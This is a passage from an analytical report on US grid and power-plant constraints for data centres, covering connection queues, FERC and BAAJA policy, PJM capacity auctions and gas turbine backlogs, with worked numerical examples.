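| Flexibility requirements | The data centre accepts a connection without guaranteed full power | Can allow earlier connection |
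| Special economic zones | Governments speed up permits near spare grid capacity | Aimed at faster permitting |

BloombergNEF assesses whether the policies are simple to design and run, how much they burden developers, whether there is strong evidence that they speed up connections, and whether they lead to cleaner power. It concludes that most are too new to evaluate how long data centres take to connect under them. Its answers on speed therefore rest on limited evidence.

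BloombergNEF cites the fall in Ohio's connection queue from 30 GW to 13 GW as evidence that financial commitments succeed. The fall is good evidence that these commitments remove applicants, but the figures don't measure how quickly data centres are connected.

If 5 GW of projects apply for 1 GW of grid capacity, a competitive process decides which projects get the capacity but doesn't add any. The winners may connect sooner while the losers wait longer, so a study that followed only the winners would wrongly show an improvement. Selection criteria also vary by country. Singapore favours projects that serve national strategic aims, Spain ranks projects by sustainability, and German grid operators give more weight to maturity and technical readiness. None of the three considers price, although the power company EDF does in a tender for French sites.

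Ireland has gone further in making data centres responsible for their own supply. Developers must bring new generation and match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. BloombergNEF expects the rules to stimulate investment in gas plants as well. Such a rule moves part of the wait from the grid connection to the power plant, so a data centre could receive a grid offer quickly and still be unable to run at full demand because its generator has not arrived.

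### Federal orders in the United States

On 23 October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to speed up the connection of large loads, defined as those above 20 MW. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, but it has historically had no power over connections for large users, as Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* explains. States and their utilities handled those connections.

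FERC responded in June 2026 with orders to six regional grid operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. These were show-cause orders, which require an operator to prove that its existing rules are adequate or else face changes. They gave the operators 60 days to address five subjects:

- faster studies of large loads, including the use of newer transmission technology
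- protection of other customers from the cost of serving large loads
- clear rules for power plants at or beside a data centre
- transmission services for users that can reduce their demand
- quick studies of new generation that would serve a nearby large load

Majkut and colleagues compared six operators' rules with these criteria on five subjects, and judged the rules plausibly sufficient in only 6 of the 30 combinations. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, did best. The New York and New England operators had no specific procedure for studying generation to serve nearby large loads. The comparison covers only written rules, so it doesn't show that data centres connect faster in SPP's area than in New York.

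PJM's experience shows how hard these rules are to change. It proposed cutting power to large loads that did not have matching new generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

In November, PJM proposed studying large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes this proposal and other operators' plans for flexible demand, new capacity and clearer costs. By 19 November, five operators had put forward plans (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*), all of which were still only proposals.

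Studying a new power plant and a nearby data centre together makes technical sense, because the plant can reduce the need for new lines, and two separate studies might miss this. But the study is only one step towards a connection. If the full wait in Virginia is seven years and the study now takes two of them, shortening the study to one year would reduce the wait to six.

### Flexible connections

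Flexible connections, like those in Batch Zero, could shorten the wait more, because engineers size a grid for its busiest hours. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and its existing users need 900 MW on the hottest afternoons but no more than 600 MW for most of the year. A new 400 MW data centre would overload the line by 300 MW on those afternoons but fit for most of the year. It would have to wait for a bigger line to get an ordinary connection, but it could get a flexible one now if it agreed to cut its demand by up to 300 MW when the line is full.

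SPP has an approved service of this kind, called CHILLS, and PJM is developing a similar one. Majkut and colleagues see both as models that other operators may copy, but they found few comparable offers elsewhere. Researchers have also published estimates of how much capacity the whole country could free through flexibility.

A growing number of flexible connections would be evidence of shorter waits, but only part of these customers' supply is guaranteed. The 400 MW data centre in the example can count on 100 MW at every hour and can usually use the other 300 MW. A record that lists 400 MW energised does not distinguish it from a site with a full guarantee. A useful record would separate firm from flexible capacity and report how often the operator cut each site's power. If cuts are rare, the distinction matters little in practice.

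### BAAJA

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA) is a US federal law that changes environmental reviews, energy permits and how data centres pay for transmission. Four senators, two from each party, introduced it on 30 September. They promised in their announcement, *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2026), that data centres would pay all their associated transmission costs. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The president signed it on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

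The bill number can be confusing because the sponsors placed their text in H.R. 2347, an unrelated bill on how damages for sexual misconduct are taxed. U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text from before the vote, kept the original tax measure as a short final division. Its energy part has separate sections on protecting ratepayers, speeding up the queues for power plants and collecting data on "computational load entities", a category that includes data centres.

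The law mainly changes who pays for transmission. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under current policy. The senators' figures spread this over a decade, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The extra cost could discourage some speculative requests, as Ohio's tariff did. The law also gives developers a reason to accept flexible connections, because sites that do may pay less for transmission.

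BAAJA's effect on connection times is harder to predict. Before the vote, Kircher and Cha (2026) argued in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that it would reduce the cost and delay of connecting data centres to the grid and to gas pipelines. They criticised this because they expect faster building to bring more pollution and give local communities less say. If they are right about the speed, BAAJA could reduce speculative requests while encouraging real ones, so the length of the queue would be a poor measure of either.

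Much of this depends on rules that FERC has not yet written. It has 90 days from the signing, until early March 2027, to propose how to share grid costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Congress may also narrow the law before then. On the day of the signing, the Senate passed an amendment, S. 5848, to exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access or other communications services. The House was likely to vote on it around 8 December. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the amendment, warned that the exemption might cover all cloud services and chatbots such as ChatGPT, in an analysis quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*. If it did, many of the largest AI data centres would avoid the new charges.

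BAAJA may prove most useful as a source of data. According to a fact sheet from one sponsor, utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centres separately. Those figures would show how much power data centres actually use, which queues and contracts can't.

### A shorter list and a faster connection

Stricter entry rules can speed up connections where the delay comes from the connection studies. If a utility has reserved capacity for a project that leaves, the next applicant may be able to use it. But if projects are waiting for a new transmission line or transformer, the wait will be just as long even if half the applicants leave.

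Even the average measured wait can fall without any project connecting sooner. Suppose four projects would take 3, 3, 6 and 8 years to connect, an average of 5. The two slowest belong to developers who have trouble raising money, and a new deposit requirement drives them out. The average falls to 3 years, but the remaining projects connect no sooner than before. A simple comparison of waits before and after Ohio's tariff could show the same false improvement, because the tariff's credit and collateral terms favour the developers best able to finish on time.

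A fairer comparison would match projects of similar size and financial strength from before and after the rule change. It could also time only the steps that the utility controls, such as the months from a complete application to a finished study, and from a signed contract to an energised substation. This would require dated records for every project, including those that shrank or dropped out. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department asked for something close to this in an October 2026 filing on PJM. The department urged continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled". It wanted to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the same records would also let researchers calculate how long data centres wait.

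## New power plants: generation queues, completed capacity and auction prices

A data centre with a grid connection still needs power plants to supply it. Three sources help show whether new plants are coming. Generation queues list projects developers hope to build. A federal inventory lists plants that are running, under construction or planned. Capacity auctions set a price for having enough plants available in a future year.

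### Projects in the generation queues

Power plants, like large loads, go through grid studies before they can connect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles the lists of waiting projects into an annual dataset. For *Queued Up* (2025), the lab and Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks power projects, collected and cleaned records from more than 50 grid operators.

The lab released its latest edition on 1 July 2026, with data to the end of 2025. It covers areas with about 98% of the country's installed generating capacity, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

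| Technology | In the queues, end of 2025 | Change in a year | Share with a draft or signed connection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 GW | −19% | 32% |
| Storage | 749 GW | −16% | 22% |
| Natural gas | 253 GW | +86% | 18% |
| Wind | 220 GW | −19% | 33% |

The total, including smaller categories, was 2,061 GW, 10% less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* links the heaviest withdrawals to that year's federal tax law, which phased out credits for renewable energy sooner, and to study deadlines in two large regions.

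California's queue has shrunk even faster, from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026. S&P Global (2026) links such falls to stricter entry rules, including FERC's Order 2023, which required grid operators to study projects in groups, collect deposits and penalise withdrawals. As with load queues, a shorter queue mostly means that projects have dropped out before being built.

Signed connection agreements are a better measure of progress, because a plant cannot connect without one. The grid operators for California and Texas each signed agreements for more than 30 GW in 2025, a record for both. MISO, whose area runs from the upper Midwest to Louisiana, and SPP also set records.

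By the end of 2025, 536 GW, or 26% of all queued capacity, had a signed or draft agreement. S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines* (2026), based on its Capital IQ data service, puts the share with an approved agreement at just over 22% in June 2026. Berkeley Lab's 26% includes drafts, and S&P Global tracks a different set of projects, so the lower figure does not mean that the share fell. The share can also rise without any new agreements when the queue shrinks. If the same 536 GW had held agreements a year earlier, the 10% fall in the queue would have raised their share from 23% to 26%.

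Comparing queue totals from different sources can also mislead. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which uses one method throughout, found that the total fell only 3.5% in the six months to June 2026, to 1,919 GW. Comparing S&P Global's June count of 1,740 GW with Berkeley Lab's figure from six months earlier would instead suggest a fall of 321 GW, or about 16%.

Of the capacity that developers applied to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Applying the 13% rate to the present queue gives about 270 GW of future plants. This is probably too low, because the rate counts every applicant, including those that gave up within months, while the present queue excludes everyone who has already left. Today's applicants also face higher deposits, which discourage the weakest projects. However, the loss of tax credits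 makes wind and solar projects less likely to be built.

Berkeley Lab found withdrawal rates above 40% even after developers had signed agreements, so the 536 GW might yield less than about 320 GW. In PJM's area, developers have terminated signed agreements for about 24 GW since 2020, more than half of it natural gas, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026).

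### How long new plants wait

Berkeley Lab puts the median time from application to operation at over five years in the regions with data. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, gives 60 months for 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

Such a median lags behind current conditions, as measured waits for data centres do. Suppose a grid receives ten applications for new plants every year. Projects that applied by 2023 take six years to start, and a reform cuts this to three years for those that apply from 2024. The plants that start in 2026 all applied in 2020, so the median is still six years. From 2027 to 2029, equal numbers of slow and fast projects start each year, and the median is 4.5 years. It reaches three years only in 2030, six years after the reform. The median would also lag if a reform made the process slower.

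Interconnection.fyi found that plants starting in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025. Half of them had applied in about 2021 or earlier, before Order 2023 existed, so faster studies under that order are unlikely to explain much of the shorter wait. Developers may have built faster. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* describes developers as hurrying to finish solar projects before federal tax incentives expire.

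The time that failed projects spend in the queue responds sooner. The median wait before withdrawal fell from 40 months in 2024 to 35 months in 2025 and 21 months in the first half of 2026. Interconnection.fyi credits Order 2023 with making developers drop weak projects earlier, which leaves more staff time for the others. A rush of new applicants could also lower the median, because only recent applicants can leave after a short wait. Some withdrawal dates are only the dates when a grid operator removed the application. In May 2026, PJM removed 353 old applications, totalling 43.1 GW, that had not moved to its new process, and some of those developers may have lost interest long before.

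*AI Meets the Grid* (2026), by the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, found that active projects in the parts of PJM and ERCOT where data centres are growing fastest have so far waited three to four years. These projects are still in the queue, and one that has waited three and a half years may need another three, so the figure doesn't show that these areas are faster than the national median of about five years. Carbon Direct adds that gas projects move through the queue significantly faster than renewables and batteries, which make up 77% of PJM's active queue and 87% of ERCOT's.

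PJM expects to process new applications in one to two years, not counting construction. Its first group under the new rules closed to applicants on 27 April 2026, so nobody will know until 2027 or 2028 whether PJM can meet that target.

On 20 November 2026, FERC approved MISO's plan to speed up its studies of older applications. MISO had warned that groups of projects totalling about 125 GW would otherwise face delays (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). The decision may save these projects time, but past completion rates suggest that much of the 125 GW will never start operating.

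### Plants that have started

The US Energy Information Administration publishes a monthly inventory of generators at power plants of at least 1 MW. Owners report each generator's size, technology, location and status (running, under construction or planned), and the month they expect a new generator to start. A new generator listed in the inventory is much closer to operating than a project in a queue.

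A researcher can measure delays by saving the January inventory and checking a year later which of the generators due that year have started. Annual totals alone can overstate how much capacity arrived on time, because they include generators delayed from earlier years. Suppose owners plan to start 60 GW in a year and 50 GW starts, but 8 GW of that is left over from the year before. Dividing the totals gives 83%, but only 42 GW of the planned 60 GW, or 70%, started on time. The comparison should also separate technologies, because solar panels produce nothing at night while gas plants can run at any hour.

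Start dates in the queues are less reliable than those in the inventory. Enverus expects only a fraction of the hundreds of gigawatts with 2026 target dates to start operating that year.

In PJM's area, far more generating capacity has been cleared to connect to the grid than is being built. Projects totalling about 57 GW have finished their studies and have signed or been offered connection agreements. Yet the July 2026 capacity auction bought only 525 MW from new and upgraded plants for the year starting in June 2028. The auction figure is lower partly because it discounts each plant for the times when it may not be available, and some developers may build without selling capacity in advance, but these factors don't come close to explaining a difference of more than a hundredfold.

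PJM argues that its queue is no longer the main obstacle. Developers have cited permits as the reason for 29% of their changes to construction milestones since 2023. Shortages of equipment such as turbines are another cause. PJM also estimates that a typical new gas plant now takes 44 months to develop, up from 24. PJM has an interest in this explanation, since critics blame its slow studies for the shortage. But the 24 GW of terminated agreements supports it, because those projects had already cleared the queue.

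Delays from the old queue continued to hold back new plants. A plant due to start by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, so developers who decided to build after data-centre demand took off in 2024 had little chance of being ready by that date.

### How PJM's auctions set a price

PJM, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available in a future year. The payment comes on top of what they earn by selling electricity. PJM sets the price in an auction:

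1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in the delivery year, which runs from June to May. The forecast includes data centres that utilities expect to connect.
2. It adds a reserve margin, which was 20% in the latest auction, so that a shortage should occur only once in ten years.
3. It discounts each plant for the risk that the plant will be unavailable when the grid is under most stress. A 100 MW plant with a rating of 79% counts as 79 MW.
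4. Owners offer their discounted capacity at a price per megawatt per day. Large users can also offer to cut their demand.
5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and compares them with a demand curve, on which it will pay more when capacity is scarce and less when there is plenty. The price where offers meet the curve goes to everyone whose offer PJM accepts.

The capacity that PJM needs, called the reliability requirement, comes from the first three steps:

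reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average rating

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a capacity requirement of 156,013 MW, which is the forecast peak multiplied by 0.9401. This implies a forecast peak of about 165,950 MW. The multiplier combines the reserve margin with the average capacity rating, so a 20% margin implies an average rating of about 78%.

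Supply and demand in the capacity market therefore both depend on PJM's assumptions. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW between the last two auctions, but the forecast peak rose by only 1,375 MW. Most of the increase came from the multiplier, which rose from 0.926. The higher ratings behind that change also increased the capacity that existing plants could sell.

### Four auctions since 2024

| Auction | Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Capacity bought × price | PJM's estimate of the price without a cap | Capacity against the requirement |
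|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | Cap not yet in force | Met |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $388.57 | Met, with no surplus |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $529.80 | 6,517 MW short |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $554.72 | 6,831 MW short |

Customers do not pay exactly the billions shown in the table, because some utilities own plants or have private contracts that protect them from the auction price. PJM (2025) first reported the December 2025 shortfall as 6,623 MW. The later figure allows for about 106 MW of demand that customers had agreed to cut when prices were high.

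PJM completed only one main capacity auction between January and November 2026, in July. It opened the next one, for 2029/30, on 9 December, with results due on 22 December (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Capacity Auction for 2029/2030 Delivery Year Opens* (2026)).

The price rose more than ninefold in the July 2024 auction, from $28.92 in the previous one. Growing demand was a major cause, but owners had also retired about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, which used up the region's surplus. PJM also rated plants more strictly for the July 2024 auction, and it estimates that this and related rule changes removed about 2,600 MW of supply. The price rise therefore overstates how much the physical balance of supply and demand changed between the two auctions.

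In the July 2026 auction, the price fell by 2.5% and PJM bought 3,733 MW more capacity, but hardly any of the extra capacity was newly built. Natural gas had the largest increase, at 5,639 MW. According to PJM's breakdown in Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, about 2,800 MW of that came from higher ratings for existing plants and about 2,000 MW from coal plants converted to gas. Upgrades to existing gas plants added only about 180 MW, and most of the rest came from plants that had not taken part in the previous auction. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW, while solar added 651 MW and batteries and hybrid plants added 273 MW.

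New and upgraded plants of all kinds contributed 2,668 MW in PJM's July 2025 auction, 774 MW in December 2025 and 525 MW in July 2026. Between the last two auctions, the total capacity of all plants and other resources in PJM's area rose by 1,294 MW before any discounts. The higher peak forecast added about 1,650 MW to the capacity needed, including reserves, so the region's shortfall grew.

High prices may still have attracted investment despite this slow response. PJM used to hold its auctions about three years before the delivery year, but it held the July 2026 auction only 23 months before. A developer who started planning a gas plant after prices rose in 2024 could not have finished it in time for that delivery year.

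### How the cap hides tightening

PJM agreed with the governors of its states and with FERC to set a price cap and floor for four auctions, including the one in December 2026. The three auctions completed so far under these limits all cleared at the cap, so a worse shortage could not have raised their prices further.

Even the small price changes in the table result from how PJM calculates the price cap. The cap is $256.75 a day per megawatt of a plant's full capacity, and PJM converts it to a price per megawatt of discounted capacity by dividing it by the rating of a reference plant. The three prices imply ratings of 78%, 77% and 79%. The price fell in July 2026 because PJM raised the reference plant's rating, so the fall doesn't indicate a change in the supply of electricity.

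PJM's simulations without the cap are more informative. The estimated price rose by 43% from July 2025 to July 2026, while the actual price fell slightly. The latest simulation also gave the Chicago area a separate price of $776.69, because lines into the area could not carry enough power from elsewhere. Under the cap, every area paid $325. PJM assumed that owners would have made the same offers without a cap but says it cannot know this, so the trend is more reliable than the exact prices.

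The cap might also make the shortage worse. PJM warns that the cap can discourage new plants and encourage owners to sell to neighbouring regions. In the December 2025 auction, about 810 MW of capacity went unsold because its owners asked for more than the cap. That was equal to an eighth of the auction's shortfall. According to the simulation, removing the cap in July 2026 would have added only 77 MW and raised costs by $13.3 billion. In the short term, then, the cap mainly affects how much customers pay. Its effect on decisions about plants for the 2030s is harder to judge.

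PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bressler, defended the cap, saying developers might not be able to build soon enough to benefit from a higher price. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas doubted that even $555 would be enough on its own to get a company to build a new gas plant at current costs. If they are right, prices near the old cap are a weak indicator of whether investment will follow, because both the old cap and $555 are below what a new plant needs.

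### Paying for demand that may not arrive

PJM has to forecast demand before the data centres exist, and customers pay for the forecast even if it is wrong. In a hypothetical region that needs 100,000 MW, owners offer exactly that much at $100 per MW-day and a further 5,000 MW at $250. Without new data centres, the price is $100 and the annual cost is $3.65 billion. If the forecast adds 4,000 MW of data centres, the price for all 104,000 MW rises to $250 and the annual cost to $9.49 billion. Customers owe the additional $5.84 billion even if nobody builds the data centres. Of that increase, $365 million goes to the extra plants and the rest goes to plants that were willing to sell for $100.

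PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion, or 40%, of the December 2025 capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost. Utility Dive (2026) reported that this figure covers both existing and forecast data centres, so it does not measure forecast demand that may never appear. The monitor considered the forecasts so uncertain that it questioned whether an auction based on them was meaningful.

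For the July 2026 auction, the monitor attributed $6.3 billion, about 38% of the cost, to data centres. Over all four auctions, data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Because the price is capped, data centres can add only a limited amount to the cost, however much power they need, so the slight fall in the latest figure doesn't show that they are putting less pressure on supply.

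Events after the July auction cast doubt on the forecast. PJM had planned a special purchase, the reliability backstop, to fill the gap of about 6,800 MW with new resources on contracts of up to 15 years. It intended to take offers from 30 September. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns over who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

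Under a revised plan filed on 29 October, PJM would open bidding on 1 March 2027, recalculate the shortfall from updated forecasts and pay an average of no more than $555 per MW-day (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). The recalculation could greatly reduce the amount PJM buys. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that it might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

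If Jefferies is right, about 90% of the July shortfall came from demand that utilities no longer expect by 2028/29, so the shortfall is a poor measure of how many power plants the region lacks. The July price might still have reached the cap without that demand, because a small shortfall would have remained. The forecasts may have fallen because developers dropped speculative projects, or because they postponed real ones that couldn't get power or equipment in time. If they postponed real projects, the lower forecasts would be a result of the limit on electricity and would make that limit look less severe than it is.

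Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) make a different objection in *Full of Cold Air*. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI infrastructure, and spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how many and which kinds of plants it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the power market, and the estimate is only reliable if the reconstruction of PJM's model is correct. But PJM's own figures give some support to the general concern, since changing the ratings alone moved thousands of megawatts of supply and demand between the last two auctions.

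### Where the three records agree and clash

Queue and auction data show that interest in gas plants has grown but few new plants of any kind are ready. Gas capacity in the queues reached 305 GW in June 2026, 23% more than six months earlier, according to Interconnection.fyi. Developers also submitted 811 projects totalling about 220 GW to PJM's latest round of applications, more than all the capacity now in its area. A trade group for power producers cites these applications as evidence that investors are responding to the shortage. But little of the gas capacity added in the July auction came from new construction.

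In 2026, connection agreements increased and measured waits fell, but PJM's shortfall grew and its auctions attracted less new capacity. This apparent conflict is partly geographic, since the record agreements were in California, Texas and the middle of the country, and PJM's shortage is weak evidence about supply there. Texas has no capacity auction to compare with PJM's.

Timing could explain much of the rest. Projects that sign agreements in 2026 may need several more years to start, and the July 2026 auction covered only the period to May 2029. If timing is the cause, new capacity should begin to rise in the next few auctions. If developers instead keep abandoning projects after signing, agreements will continue to grow while new capacity in the auctions stays near 500 MW.

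The federal inventory lists generators under construction separately from those only planned, so it can help distinguish the two explanations before the plants are due to run. Growth in gas capacity under construction in PJM's states would be the earliest firm evidence that projects in the queue there are being built. The auction price will be less helpful in December 2026, because another result at the cap would fit either explanation.

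## Order books and delivery times for turbines and transformers

A gas plant can't run until a manufacturer delivers its turbine, the machine that burns gas and spins a generator. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan supply most of the large ones. A consultant quoted in Fortune said only a few companies can make the most efficient models. The manufacturers' order books extend into the 2030s, so they can reveal a shortage earlier than records of completed plants. But headline totals combine firm orders with weaker commitments, and they include customers around the world.

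### From reservation to delivery

A customer usually reserves a place in the factory's schedule, then signs a firm order, then takes delivery. Contracts are confidential and their terms vary, so this table uses invented amounts for a 400 MW turbine that costs $160 million.

| Stage | What the customer has | What it loses by withdrawing | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot reservation | A paid claim on a future place in production | Usually the deposit | $8 million |
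| Firm order | A contract for a particular machine, with staged payments | A fee that rises as the factory buys parts and builds | $30 million early, $100 million late |
| Delivery | The turbine | It can no longer cancel, only store or resell the machine | The price paid minus the resale price |

A reservation is worth most when prices are rising. If it fixes the price and new customers later have to pay 20% more, the holder saves $32 million, four times its $8 million deposit, and would probably keep the slot even if its project was in doubt. If prices fell by 20% instead, the holder could give up the deposit and buy the same turbine elsewhere for $32 million less. A low number of cancellations during a boom is therefore weak evidence of how many customers would stay in a downturn.

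Strictly, backlog includes only firm orders. When a customer converts a reservation into an order, the backlog grows but the combined total of orders and reservations stays the same. That total rises when customers sign new contracts and falls when the factory ships turbines or customers cancel.

### GE Vernova's order book

GE Vernova publishes the most detailed figures. Firm orders made up only 46% of its combined total of 116 GW, though headlines tend to call the whole total a backlog, as in Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*.

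| End of | Firm orders | Reservations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 29 GW | 33 GW | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | about 40 GW | about 43 GW | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | about 44 GW | about 56 GW | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW |
| September 2026 | – | – | 122 GW |

The combined totals for December and March come from GE Vernova's first-quarter release (2026). The September 2026 total comes from its third-quarter release (2026), which headlined the figure without splitting it. The first split comes from Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025), and the June split comes from Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

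The splits marked "about" are estimates calculated backwards from June. In the second quarter GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations into orders and shipped 3 GW. Levin (2026), in *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*, reports that in the first quarter the company converted 6 GW, shipped 4 GW and signed 21 GW of new contracts, of which 2 GW were firm orders from the start. The estimates assume that another 2 GW went directly into orders in the second quarter.

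Between September 2025 and June 2026, firm orders rose by 83% and reservations by 91%, so firm commitments grew almost as fast as weaker ones. Reservations remained the larger part of the total.

GE Vernova signed about 11 GW of new turbine contracts in the third quarter of 2026, although its total under contract rose by only 6 GW. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report based on Data Center Dynamics' coverage, puts new contracts at 52 GW for the first nine months of the year. The company had signed 21 GW in the first quarter and 20 GW in the second. It must have shipped about 5 GW in the third quarter, assuming that nobody cancelled.

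New contracts therefore fell by almost half while shipments rose. This could be an early sign that the limit is loosening, but one quarter is too short to establish it because a few large deals can move the figure. GE Vernova raised its target for the end of 2026 from 125 to at least 130 GW. To reach it while shipping another 5 GW, the company would have to sign about 13 GW in the fourth quarter.

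### How much of it is for data centres

GE Vernova's published figures only partly show how much of its demand comes from data centres. In October 2025, large cloud companies held about a third of its paid reservations, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. A year later, data-centre operators made up about 20% of its roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, ServerNews reported. These figures don't show a decline, because the first is a share of reservations and the second a share of customers, and one data-centre company may buy far more than a small utility.

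Both figures also leave out indirect demand. If a utility orders a turbine to supply a new data centre, GE Vernova's customer is the utility. Data centres therefore probably make up a larger share of final demand than of buyers.

Siemens Energy expects customers worldwide to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). This includes a "base market" of 70 to 80 GW, driven mainly by countries replacing coal with gas. Data centres are the main source of the remaining demand, which is roughly 35% of the total (40 GW of 115 GW, using the midpoints). Most of the competition for turbines may therefore come from buyers unconnected to AI, and a slowdown in AI spending would free only part of the factories' output.

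### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of turbine orders at the end of March 2026. Jaffe (2026) reported that the company booked another 15 GW in the following quarter, raising its backlog to 69 GW, and that Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines had reached 35 GW.

The Siemens Energy figure appears to cover only orders, so it should be compared with GE Vernova's 53 GW of orders rather than its 116 GW of orders and reservations combined. By that measure, Siemens Energy's order book is about 30% larger. Siemens Energy expected its own combined total to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September 2026, still below GE Vernova's.

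Siemens Energy had earlier delivery dates than GE Vernova. In late June it was "booked out" until its 2028 financial year, and slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. A month later GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031. A developer might have got a turbine sooner from Siemens Energy, so GE Vernova's wait alone somewhat overstates the shortage.

The three companies' totals also exclude orders placed with new competitors. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of turbines ordered in the United States, according to a headline on ServerNews. If buyers move to Doosan, the established companies' order books could shrink even if demand does not fall.

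### How long the order book would take to clear

GE Vernova planned to reach an annual production rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, and it appears to have done so, since it shipped an estimated 5 GW that quarter. At 20 GW a year, the 116 GW under contract in June equals 5.8 years of output.

The company also plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. For the years between, the table below assumes equal annual steps, which gives 22 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029.

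| Period | Output | Total since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW | 32 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 56 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 83 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 113 GW |
| Early 2031 | 3 GW | 116 GW |

The same order book would clear in about 4.6 years, over a year sooner than at a constant 20 GW. This estimate is consistent with the company having begun to take reservations for 2031. A customer might receive a turbine earlier or later than this average suggests, because the factory makes several models and can't always use a slot for one to build another.

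The total can grow even while the factories speed up. GE Vernova signed 52 GW of contracts in nine months and shipped about 13 GW, so the total would have risen even if output had doubled. If the total grew to 135 GW, 16% more than in June 2026, and output reached 30 GW a year, the wait at that rate would be 4.5 years, compared with the 5.8 years calculated at 20 GW a year.

So far, though, the wait has lengthened. Under the same production plan, the 83 GW under contract at the end of 2025 would have taken about 3.7 years to deliver, and the 122 GW at the end of September 2026 would take about 4.7 years. Deliveries also rose over this period, so the longer wait means that demand was outgrowing supply.

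A buyer would still face a long wait for a large turbine even after substantial cancellations. If half the reservations in June disappeared, 84.5 GW would remain, and the factories would need about three and a half years to clear it.

GE Vernova is expanding mainly by adding machinery to its existing factories. It had installed about 325 new machines by the middle of 2026 and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Levin also lists a $160 million expansion of its turbine factory in Greenville, South Carolina. Much of the increase to 30 GW should fit on its existing sites, which makes the plan quicker and less risky than building new factories. The 2030 target depends on suppliers and workers as well as machines, so shipments are better evidence of progress than the number of machines installed.

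### Delivery dates, prices and conversions

The first year with free production slots measures scarcity more directly than the total under contract, because it already reflects manufacturers' planned expansion of capacity.

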